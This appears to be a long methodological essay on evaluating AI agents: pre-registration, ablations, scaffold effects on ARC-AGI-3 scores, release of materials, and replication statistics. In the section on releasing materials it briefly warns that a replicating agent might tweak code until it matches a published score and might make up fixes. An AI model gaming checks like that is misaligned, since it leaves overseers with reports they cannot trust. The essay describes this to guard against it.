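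The trial was pre-registered but still had too little data. The plan assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core tasks. The real rates were far lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The null result is therefore compatible with either a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm.

Other AI trials register only some of their measures, or none. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a study of AI coaching, pre-registered the six dimensions of empathy on which a language model scored the participants' conversations. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, AI evaluation has no design or reporting standards of its own for studies of how much AI helps people. The standard suggests borrowing registries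 and guidelines from medicine and the social sciences.

### The case against pre-registration

The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that experiments on language models are too cheap and quick for registration to matter, since one can cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments are the easiest to repeat until one works. Reviews of existing studies are also cheap to re-analyse, and medical researchers register them for this reason. Horton and colleagues have a point when readers can cheaply rerun an experiment with their own variations. Their point applies less to the comparison of A and B, which takes 4,000 attempts of up to 50 minutes each.

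A more damaging objection is that researchers can explore the data first and register afterwards. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) raise it in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, through a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The first imagines Hippocrates looking at data from his patients, dropping the hypothesis that fails and registering only the one that fits. The second replies that researchers should register before collecting data. The first objects that each dataset could then support only one registered study, and language researchers reuse datasets all the time. The second welcomes the need for new datasets, because new test sets would keep the field from tuning its methods to old ones.

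Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose their pilot tests, which works only if they are honest. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman admits that the template she developed with Hofman and colleagues is "still an honor system". She values it mainly as a way for researchers to avoid fooling themselves, and warns against treating registration as a mark of good science. Fresh tasks or the next-model protocol are better for outsiders who need proof.

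Pre-registration might also discourage exploration. Søgaard and colleagues give the example of a 2019 study of a multilingual model, which found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. The study could hardly have listed all its possible findings in advance. Supporters reply that such work doesn't need to be registered, only labelled as exploratory. But if reviewers start to favour registered studies, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses. Søgaard and colleagues would therefore require registration only for confirmatory studies in areas where a false positive could do serious harm, such as medical or legal software. By that standard, a test used to decide whether a hospital buys a system should be registered, but a benchmark comparison for a research blog need not be.

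Gundersen (2021), in *The Case Against Registered Reports*, raises practical problems with registered reports, the form of pre-registration that requires peer review. The format doesn't suit theoretical or exploratory work, the extra review takes time, and most AI conferences have a single deadline. None of the 20 leading AI journals he checked offered registered reports, though 18 encouraged authors to share code and data. He still concludes that he can't make a case against registered reports and that journals should support them.

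Those journals' preference for shared code and data reflects another common view, that openness makes registration unnecessary. Vaccaro responds that released code lets others repeat the reported experiment but doesn't reveal the prompts and models the researchers tried and dropped. Reviewers then have to find out whether other reasonable choices give a different answer, and they rarely have the time or money to do so.

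Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, offers the most developed version of the argument for openness. He argues that readers need to know whether an analysis is better than the alternatives, regardless of which one the researchers originally planned. They can judge that from a clear rationale, open data and materials, and checks of whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses. If researchers explain that they adjusted for a variable because it correlated with the outcome, readers can see that the choice depended on the data and correct for it, even without a registered plan. Rubin adds that hiding relevant data would be fraud, and that someone willing to commit fraud could also fake a registration.

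He also argues that unreported tests matter only if they bear on the claim. If a woman reports a positive pregnancy test, the result is less believable if she hid 99 negative ones, but not if she hid the result of a drug test.

How well this works for an AI evaluation depends on when the choice was made. If the evaluator releases every patch from A and B, readers can apply another scoring rule or drop a disputed task and see whether A still leads. Rubin is right that they don't need a plan for that. But they can't rescore a prompt the evaluator tried and deleted, and many people who leave out such trials consider them part of setup and don't see the omission as fraud. A registered plan is most useful for choices that determine which data exist, such as the prompts, the number of runs and when to stop. A complete log of every run would provide much of the same benefit if readers could verify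 that it was complete.

### Faults that a registered plan leaves in place

An evaluator can follow a plan exactly and still measure the wrong thing. The plan for A and B commits the evaluator to judging patches by the hidden tests. If those tests pass more of A's wrong patches than of B's, the evaluator may report a false lead for A. Contamination that favours A would have the same effect.

Registration can even make such a fault harder to correct. If the evaluator discovers the weak tests after seeing that A has won, changing the scoring looks like the kind of deviation that registration is meant to prevent, but keeping it means publishing a score they no longer believe. They would have to report both scores and explain the difference.

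It is better to check the scorer before registering and to state in the plan how the evaluator will correct both scores if human grades show that the tests make different errors on A's work than on B's.

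## Running ablations to find what caused a result

The registered comparison can show that agent A beats agent B, but not whether A won because of its model or some part of its scaffold. Ablations test these explanations one at a time. The term comes from physiology, where experimenters removed parts of animals' brains to learn what those parts did.

An ablation is a controlled experiment, and it is easier to control than a medical trial, where one patient can't take both the drug and the placebo at the same time. The evaluator can start A with and without its retry loop from identical copies of the same container, so each task serves as its own comparison. Results still vary by chance between attempts, and the evaluator should alternate between variants, as in the main comparison.

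Researchers have often skipped ablations. Lipton and Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that many papers introduced several changes at once without testing them separately. Sometimes only one of the changes had helped, and sometimes the improvement came from more careful tuning.

### What replaces the removed part

Suppose A's scaffold adds a retry loop and retrieval to a bare agent that can run commands and submit one patch. The retry loop tries again when the project's own tests fail. Retrieval searches the project for files related to the bug and puts them in the prompt.

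The simplest way to ablate retrieval is to put nothing in its place. But this shortens the prompt, which alone may help or hurt. Substituting random files of the same total length keeps the prompt's length constant, so the comparison shows how much finding the right files helps. Replacing retrieval with a plain keyword search would show whether the more elaborate version is worth building. "Without retrieval" could describe any of these variants, so researchers have to specify which one they ran.

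Removing a component carelessly can also break the agent. If retrieval is removed but the instructions still tell the model to read the retrieved files, the model may waste steps looking for them, and retrieval will seem more valuable than it is. Reading a few logs from each variant is usually enough to catch this.

Removing part of a system can change how its answers are graded. In the main version of Khoeurn and colleagues' five-agent system, the last agent checks the finished answer, but its verdict never alters that answer. When they removed the verdict from the record shown to an AI judge, some grades changed, although the answers were identical. Someone who switched off the checking agent and saw the scores move could easily have concluded that it affected the quality of the answers. Showing the judge only the final answers prevents this error.

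### Whether to tune each variant again

In the registered plan, the evaluator chose A's instructions from 20 versions, all tried on the full agent, so those instructions may not suit an agent with a part missing. Running the reduced agent with the old instructions shows how much A would lose if the part stopped working. Re-tuning the reduced agent by trying 20 new versions of the instructions on the same 60 development tasks shows how much better A is than the best agent the developer could have built without the part. The loss after re-tuning is usually smaller, and it is the better guide to whether the part was worth building.

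Re-tuning baselines has erased much claimed progress. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom used the same automated method to tune several designs. The LSTM, which dates from 1997, beat newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GANs, a type of image generator. Most versions scored about the same once each had enough tuning and random restarts.

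A weak baseline can produce a large gain. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93% of the problems. The unedited model scored 44% to 52% under the same token limit when its long-form thinking mode was off, which is the default. The edit therefore repaired a fault that users could avoid by keeping the default setting. Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself in this way, and raised its score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

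Readers need to know how much tuning a baseline got to judge whether the comparison with it is fair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. For an ablation, that record should cover each variant separately.

### Holding compute, tokens and attempts equal

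A retry loop gives an agent more attempts, tokens and time, any of which can raise its score even if the loop is badly designed. Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments showed, through the gap between one-attempt and five-attempt success rates, that extra attempts alone can raise a score substantially.

Two control variants help to separate these explanations. The first has no loop but can use as many tokens on each task as the full agent did, which shows the effect of longer work. The second makes several independent attempts and submits the first patch that passes the project's own tests, so it measures the effect of extra attempts without feedback from earlier failures. If the full agent beats both, the feedback from failed tests probably helps.

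*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for such controls. It compared elaborate published agents on the coding benchmark HumanEval with simple ones that just called the model again when its code failed the problem's example tests. The simple agents were about as accurate, and one elaborate agent cost more than 50 times as much as the simple agent that matched it. HumanEval's problems are short, and models and agents have both changed a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about which scaffolds are worth paying for now. But it is still sound to compare every elaborate agent with a simple one on a similar budget.

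The same problem arises with retrieval, where a system may do better only because it puts more text in the prompt. Khoeurn and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Han and colleagues compared ordinary retrieval with a version that organizes passages in a graph. Most of the performance gap disappeared once both could retrieve the same number of tokens. Khoeurn and colleagues also say their own main comparison can't isolate the effect of adding agents, because their system and the basic one differ in retrieval, prompts and organization.

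An evaluator can't hold everything equal at once. Two agents with the same token budget will differ in cost if their models have different prices, and in running time if one model is slower. The evaluator should choose which quantity to fix based on the claim being tested. For a buyer, it is usually money. The evaluator can then report the other quantities, but it is better to run each variant at several budgets, because an agent that leads on a small budget may fall behind on a large one.

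### Two parts that work together

Testing both of A's parts takes four variants. Suppose their average scores are:

| | No retrieval | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **No retries** | 50% | 51% |
| **Retries** | 56% | 62% |

Adding retrieval to the bare agent gains 1 point, but removing it from the full agent costs 6. For retries, the figures are 6 and 11. Neither way of measuring is wrong. The parts simply help more together than apart, and the interaction measures by how much:

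$$(62 - 56) - (51 - 50) = 5 \text{ points}$$

A paper that reports only removals would credit retries with 11 points and retrieval with 6. These add up to 17 points, but the full agent beats the bare one by only 12, because both figures include the 5-point interaction. Reporting only additions would leave the interaction out and account for just 7 points.

The Shapley value is a standard way to get shares that add up to 12 points. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings. It averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Adding retrieval raises the score by 1 point if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 3.5. Adding retries raises it by 6 points if they come first and 11 if they come second, so their share is 8.5.

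| Quantity | Retrieval | Retries | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when added to the bare agent | 1 | 6 | What should the owner of a bare agent install first? |
| Loss when removed from the full agent | 6 | 11 | What would A lose without this part? |
| Shapley share | 3.5 | 8.5 | How should the parts divide the credit for 12 points? |
| Interaction | 5 | 5 | Does each part help more when the other is present? |

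The Shapley share is the easiest of these to misread because it doesn't predict the result of any experiment. Retrieval's share is 3.5 points, but adding retrieval doesn't raise the score of any version of A by 3.5 points.

The ablation also doesn't show why the interaction occurs. Perhaps retrieval works better when it can use the error message from a failed test. The evaluator could test this explanation with a fifth variant that allows retrieval only before the first attempt. A score of about 57% would support it.

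Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences because they combine the noise of four scores. On the fixed 400 tasks, with A's within-item variance of 0.08 in every variant, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{4\,\sigma_w^2}{nK}} = \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.08}{400K}}$$

This gives the interaction a standard error of 2.8 points with one run of each variant and 1.3 with five. The 95% interval for the 5-point interaction is −0.5 to 10.5 after one run and 2.5 to 7.5 after five. A simple difference between two variants has a standard error of 2.0 points after one run and 0.9 after five. The Shapley shares have even smaller standard errors, 1.4 and 0.6 points, because each uses all four scores and halves the result.

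An interaction is often smaller than the effects that produce it, which makes it even harder to detect. Detecting an interaction half the size of a simple difference takes eight times as many runs of each variant, and there are twice as many variants to run. To extend the result to similar tasks, the evaluator computes the interaction for each task and treats the 400 values as a sample, as in the paired comparison.

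### Agents with many parts

An agent with $k$ parts has $2^k$ possible variants. Five parts give 32 variants, and running each one five times on 400 tasks takes 64,000 attempts. Most researchers instead remove one part at a time, which takes six variants, including the full agent.

That shortcut fails when parts can stand in for each other. Suppose an agent has two ways of finding the right file, and either is enough. Removing either one alone doesn't lower the score, so someone looking only at single removals could conclude that finding the right file doesn't matter. Removing both at once would show that it does. Statisticians have long used designs that fall between removing one part at a time and testing every combination. With five parts, 16 well-chosen variants are enough to estimate each part's average effect and every interaction between two parts, provided that interactions among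 three or more are negligible.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) concludes that the system's performance comes from many complementary choices and not from any single component. The system combines several agents that write and test programs, a refiner that revises their answers, persistent notes, a compressed model and, in some submissions, further training by reinforcement learning. It scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3. If the parts are complementary, as A's are, removing any one from the full system will lower the score a lot, and adding any one on its own will raise it only a little. If they are substitutes, removing any one will lower the score only a little. Testing both single removals and single additions can distinguish these cases, while a leaderboard score is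 consistent with both.

### How much the setup changes scores on ARC-AGI-3

Recent evidence on scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, and 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

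In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize calls each setup a harness, but they differ in the scaffold, specifically in what the model can remember. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction.

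ARC Prize published more detailed figures for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |
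| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |

This is an ablation with two factors, and they interact strongly. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points in the standard setup but only 0.6 with the adapter. Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve. ARC Prize gives one score for each combination and no intervals, so the differences within the adapter column may be noise. The gaps between the columns are far too large for noise to be a likely explanation.

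Extra compute can't explain the adapter's advantage either, because the adapter used fewer tokens at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both setups solved, it used 49% fewer.

The table doesn't show which feature of the adapter made the difference. An earlier experiment leaves the same question open. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had noticed that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With its reasoning retained, the model spent less time thinking before each move, which fits OpenAI's explanation that it no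 longer had to work out the game again each time.

OpenAI describes both settings as helpful but gives no score for either one alone. It also set the memory limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, which it considers a small difference because most of the text is game grids that take about one token per character. The experiment shows that the combined changes work, but it would have taken two more variants, each with one setting switched on, to show how much of the 25 points came from each setting.

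A scaffold built for these games raised the same model's score much further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games. However, Sol replayed any game with a first score below 80 at a higher effort setting, and the better score counted, which can only raise the total. The replays are very unlikely to explain most of the gain from 13.3%, but they could explain the last few points. Giving the model the same second try without Schema would show how much the replays contributed.

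### Whether the credit belongs to the model or the setup

When GPT-6 Astra came out, The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasted the 99.9% that OpenAI had celebrated with the 62.7% Astra scored on the benchmark's own software. The complaint that the lower number was missing is fair, but the headline's conclusion doesn't follow. Astra's 99.9% needed both the new model and the setup, just as A's 62% needs both retries and retrieval. The older GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with its reasoning retained and compaction on, so those features alone don't produce a score near 100%. This comparison is rough because Sol's figure is for the public games and Astra's is for a separate, semi-private set.

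Comparisons across dates have a similar problem. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, but the lower figure comes from the standard setup and the higher one matches the result with the adapter. Subtracting one from the other gives a gain of 92 points between models released less than two months apart. The standard setup gives a better measure of the improvement in the model itself, which was still about 55 points, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

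Rankings may also change. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup. ARC Prize's page lists Fable at 97.72% without naming the setup. That score probably comes from an adapter, because the page's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
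| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

If that inference is right, Fable scores about 11 points higher than Astra in one setup and about 2 points lower in the other. Astra's 2-point lead is weak evidence about which model is better because the scores are so close to the maximum, but the standard result clearly doesn't carry over to the other setup.

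### A common setup or each model's best

ARC Prize defends its standard setup by saying that it gives every model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve the games. It expects a truly general AI to succeed under these conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol by saying it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. If every developer supplies its own setup, the score also partly measures how much work went into that setup, and a company with more engineers can do more of that work. Schema is an example of how far such work can go.

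But using identical software for every model may still favor some of them. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, so a setup that deletes it handicaps them more than it does a model trained to write everything in its notes. The gaps in the table above, from about 16 to 48 points, suggest that the standard setup suits some models much better than others. OpenAI also points out that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use both of the settings it turned on, so scores with those settings should better reflect the performance customers get.

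Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim is precise. One legitimate setup in which a model solves these games is enough to show that it can, and the adapter result shows this for Astra. A low score in the standard setup doesn't contradict that. To claim that one model is better than another, an evaluator needs to test both in a shared setup or put equal effort into a separate setup for each, and preferably the better model leads both ways. A comparison with people also has to account for tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run code, but it treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such tools.

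ARC Prize now reports both setups with labels, which is the right policy as long as people quote the labels along with the scores. An adapter should also include only features that ordinary customers can use on other tasks. Retained reasoning and compaction easily meet this standard, but a program written to solve ARC-AGI-3 games does not, and its score should be credited to the program and the model together.

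### Reporting an ablation

The following table uses invented numbers to show how the evaluator might report the ablations of agent A. The evaluator ran each variant five times on the 400 tasks. The intervals come from the registered paired test, so they apply to similar tasks from the same projects.

| Variant | Planned | Runs | Score | Difference from full A (95% interval) | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
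| Full agent A | Yes | 5 | 62% | | $1.20 |
| Agent B in its own scaffold | Yes | 5 | 58% | −4.0 (−7.3 to −0.7) | $0.80 |
| A without retries | Yes | 5 | 51% | −11.0 (−13.6 to −8.4) | $0.70 |
| B's model in A's scaffold | Yes | 5 | 61% | −1.0 (−4.3 to 2.3) | $0.90 |
| A without retrieval | No | 5 | 56% | −6.0 (−8.6 to −3.4) | $1.00 |
| A without retries or retrieval | No | 5 | 50% | −12.0 (−14.6 to −9.4) | $0.50 |
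| A without retries, with the full agent's token budget | No | 5 | 54% | −8.0 (−10.6 to −5.4) | $1.20 |
| A with random files in place of retrieved ones | No | 5 | 55% | −7.0 (−9.6 to −4.4) | $1.20 |

Below the table, the evaluator would add: "These are all the variants we ran on the 400 tasks. We deleted references to missing parts from the instructions but did not retune any variant. The planned ablations are confirmatory, with Holm's correction for two comparisons, and the unplanned ones are exploratory."

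Under the registered rule, the evaluator can attribute part of A's score to the retry loop but none of A's lead to its model. Removing the loop lowers the score significantly, while A's model beats B's by only 1 point in the same scaffold (p = 0.55). The evaluator had tuned that scaffold's instructions for A's model, which should have helped A, so a lack of re-tuning can't explain the small lead. The interval still extends to a 4-point lead for A's model, and nobody tested the models in B's scaffold, where they may compare differently. But the sentence "A is better at fixing software bugs" now needs a qualification, because readers who attribute the lead to the model would probably be wrong.

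In the unplanned variants, giving A more tokens without the loop recovers 3 of the 11 points, so most of the loop's benefit probably comes from running the tests and trying again. Adding random files does no better than adding none, which suggests that retrieval helps by finding the right files. Both findings are exploratory and still need confirmation.

The six ablations took 12,000 attempts and cost $11,000, compared with $4,000 for the main comparison. Unlike the main comparison, they also let a buyer calculate the cost of each additional solved task. The full agent costs 70 cents more per attempt than the bare one and solves 12 more tasks in every hundred, which works out to about $5.80 per additional task.

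## Releasing what another team needs to repeat the evaluation

The plan for A and B ended with a promise to release all patches, logs and analysis code. With those files, another team could confirm that A's patches passed the tests 62% of the time. The team couldn't run A again without the scaffold, the settings and access to the same model, and it couldn't collect comparable tasks without knowing how the evaluator chose the first 400. The evaluator should therefore decide which checks other teams will be able to make before choosing which files to publish.

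### Four levels of checking

| Check | What the other team needs | How close the result should be | What a mismatch can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score the saved outputs | Every patch, the hidden tests, the scoring and analysis code | Identical | Counting errors, unreported exclusions, unstable tests |
| Rerun the same configuration | The items, harness, scaffold, prompts, containers and settings, and access to the same model version | Within run-to-run variation | A lucky run, a changed model, an unrecorded setting |
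| Rebuild the evaluation from its description | The items, access to the same model, and a written method detailed enough for someone to write new code from it | Within run-to-run variation | A bug or an undocumented choice that affected the score |
| Test the claim on new items | A definition of the wider population of items and the procedure for collecting them | Within the uncertainty for generalized accuracy | Contamination, tuning to the old items, an unusual set of items |

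*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 63.7 on MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another that used a different harness. Rerunning either harness would probably have produced the same score again, so only a comparison with independently written code could reveal how heavily the score depended on the harness.

Researchers disagree about which of these checks to call a "reproduction" and which a "replication". *Reproducibility in the Era of AI Agents* (Jimmy Lin, 2026) follows the Association for Computing Machinery in reserving "replication" for results obtained with independently developed materials. By that definition, rerunning agent A from the evaluator's files is only a reproduction, but many other researchers would call it a replication. It is safer to say exactly what the second team reused.

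Published code is often not enough even to rerun an evaluation. Lin notes that the repository may lack the relevant files, or the code may be broken or may run but give very different results. He argues that AI agents now do much of this work and that researchers should design their materials for agents. Agents persist through tedious work and can usually repair small faults, such as a file path that exists only on the original author's computer. But they make up fixes and don't always stop when they should.

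An agent replicating the evaluation could, if given the published score of 62%, keep adjusting the code until it gets that score. The second team can reduce this risk by withholding the score until the rerun is finished and recording every change the agent makes.

### The files to release

For the comparison of A and B, a complete release would contain:

1. **Items.** The 400 tasks themselves, each with its instruction, container image, hidden tests and reference patch, and a description of how the evaluator selected them.
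2. **Models.** The exact version of each model, the company that served it and the dates of the runs. For a downloaded model, the exact weights file and the software that ran it.
3. **Code.** The harness and both scaffolds, each with its commit hash (an identifier for one saved state of the code), and the versions of all the packages they use.
4. **Prompts and settings.** Every prompt in full, including tool descriptions, with the temperature, reasoning effort and maximum number of tokens.
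5. **Budgets and machines.** The 50-minute deadline, the memory limit, the rule for repeating attempts, and whether the agents had web access.
6. **Results for each attempt.** One row for every attempt by each agent at each task, in all five runs.
7. **Outputs and logs.** The final patches, the output of the tests and the full record of what each agent did.
8. **Failures and exclusions.** Every crash, repeated attempt and removed task, with the reason and the date of the decision.
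9. **Analysis.** The registered plan, any deviations from it, and the code that produces each number in the report.
10. **Interests.** Who paid for the evaluation, and any relationship between the evaluator and the agents' developers.

Much of this list matches guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which tells evaluators to keep full logs along with the model version, provider, commit hash and settings. If a language model grades the answers, they should keep its logs too. The network also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, which makes it harder to pass off a lucky trial run as the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), lists disclosure of interests among its minimum requirements.

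The file of results could look like this:

| Agent | Run | Task | What happened | Passed | Minutes | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 017 | Submitted a patch | Yes | 12 | Yes |
| A | 1 | 018 | Reached the deadline | No | 50 | Yes |
| A | 1 | 019 | Provider's server failed | – | 3 | No, repeated |
| A | 1 | 019 | Submitted a patch | No | 27 | Yes |

People are most tempted to delete the third row. Keeping it lets a reader check whether A got more repeated attempts than B, or count server failures as failures and see whether A still leads.

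To repeat an evaluation, another team needs the test items themselves, because the script that selects them may pick different ones when rerun. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a large public collection of language model tests, and compared their scores with the official ones item by item. They could not do this for one benchmark because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the same selection procedure picked different items.

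Raw outputs explained another mismatch, on a reasoning benchmark. The official records for a model called Pythia contained empty answers, which had scored zero, while in the rerun the model gave real answers and scored low but above zero. Something had probably gone wrong while serving the model in the official run, but the official average alone would have suggested that it couldn't do the task. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the rerun scores agreed well with the official ones overall.

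The release also needs the exact formula for the score, because two teams can use one name for different quantities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. It is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

where $L$ is the model's total prediction error on the text and $N$ is the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. For the model Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from the same value of $L$. Someone who compared one team's figure for the original model with another team's figure for a compressed version could see a large loss of quality that never happened.

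Full logs let other teams ask questions the evaluator didn't think of. Princeton University researchers used an AI auditor to look for broken rules in agents' logs from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which count the same as any other failure in a pass rate.

### What published results leave out

In 2024, Stanford researchers led by Anka Reuel assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that the results of most weren't easy to replicate. Two projects from 2026 collect published results on a much larger scale and record which details are missing.

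Every Eval Ever is a common file format and a public database. Each record lists who produced a score, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and what the score means. A separate file can hold the results for each item. Contributors can leave fields blank. The database keeps conflicting records, so it can hold both LLaMA scores. By May 2026, it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that came in 31 formats.

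Batzner and colleagues found that, on average, only 23% of a format's results included the temperature and 27% included the platform that ran the model. These averages count every format equally, however many results it contributes. The platform was unknown or missing in 98% of all individual results.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a reporting tool on top of this database. They combined its results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric had the minimum information needed for a rerun. That minimum is the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, it also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

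At least one of these fields was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations. Every result on an agent benchmark lacked both the plan and the limits. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers had filled in none of the basic fields, while outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% on average.

These figures describe only the database, not everything that evaluators have published. Many of its results come from leaderboards, so a developer may have given the temperature in a technical report that nobody has added. Some companies also don't let users set the temperature of their reasoning models, so there is nothing to report. But the minimum is very low and doesn't include hardware or random seeds, so a result that meets it may still be impossible to rerun.

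The database's field for a link to a pre-registration was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This is weak evidence about how many evaluators pre-register, because a pre-registration usually covers one study that uses a benchmark, not the benchmark itself. But nobody has yet linked these plans to the benchmark records, so a reader who looks up a score in the database won't find a plan even if one exists.

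Independent repetition is also rare. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, often a leaderboard rather than the developer. Developer-only reporting was most common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and very rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

Reuel and colleagues report that different parties disagreed by more than 5% on 7.2% of all the pairs that several parties had reported. Among the 181 cases in which different organizations had reported the same metric, the share was 51.9% (94 cases). The second figure is closer to what a reader wants to know, but it rests on few cases, and the organizations may have used different settings.

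The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose the threshold means five percentage points, two organizations each run the same model once, and the model's answers vary as much as agent A's. The two scores would differ by more than five points about half the time on a 30-item benchmark and about 1% of the time on a 400-item one. On 10,000 items, a two-point gap would be five standard errors, which is clear evidence of a real difference, but the tool wouldn't flag it. Some of the 94 disagreements are probably noise, but we can't tell how many without the number of items and runs for each one.

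### Judging whether a result has replicated

Suppose another team runs agent A five times and gets 59.5% instead of 62%. Whether the 2.5-point drop is meaningful depends on which tasks the team used.

If it used the same 400 tasks, only the variation between attempts can produce a gap by chance. With A's within-item variance of 0.08, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.08}{400 \times 5}} = 0.9 \text{ points}$$

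If the team used 400 new tasks of the same kind, the choice of tasks adds A's between-item variance of 0.16:

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.16 + 0.08/5}{400}} = 3.0 \text{ points}$$

| Tasks in the second study | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| The same 400 | 0.9 points | 0.7 to 4.3 |
| 400 new ones | 3.0 points | −3.3 to 8.3 |

The drop on the same tasks is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Something differed between the studies, perhaps the model behind the company's server, the memory limit or a software package. The team can use the results for each attempt to narrow down the cause. Two single runs by an unchanged agent A should disagree on about 16% of the tasks, or 64 of 400, because the expected disagreement rate is twice the within-item variance of 0.08. The team can check whether disagreements are far more common than that, and whether nearly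 all the lost passes come from one project.

On new tasks, chance could easily produce a drop this large. But this doesn't show that A's score replicated, because the interval also includes a real drop of 8 points. No second study on new tasks, however large, could establish agreement to within 3 points, because the first study's uncertainty is 4.1 points on either side. The second team should work this out and register what it will count as success before spending any money.

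The original 95% interval is too narrow for checking whether a new score is consistent with the first. The new score has its own chance error, so only about 83% of equally large repeats would land inside that interval. For A, the original interval is 57.9% to 66.1%, while the range that should contain 95% of repeats on 400 new tasks is 56.2% to 67.8%. ISED encourages using the original interval for this check by describing a confidence interval as the range of scores to expect if the evaluation were repeated with similar questions.

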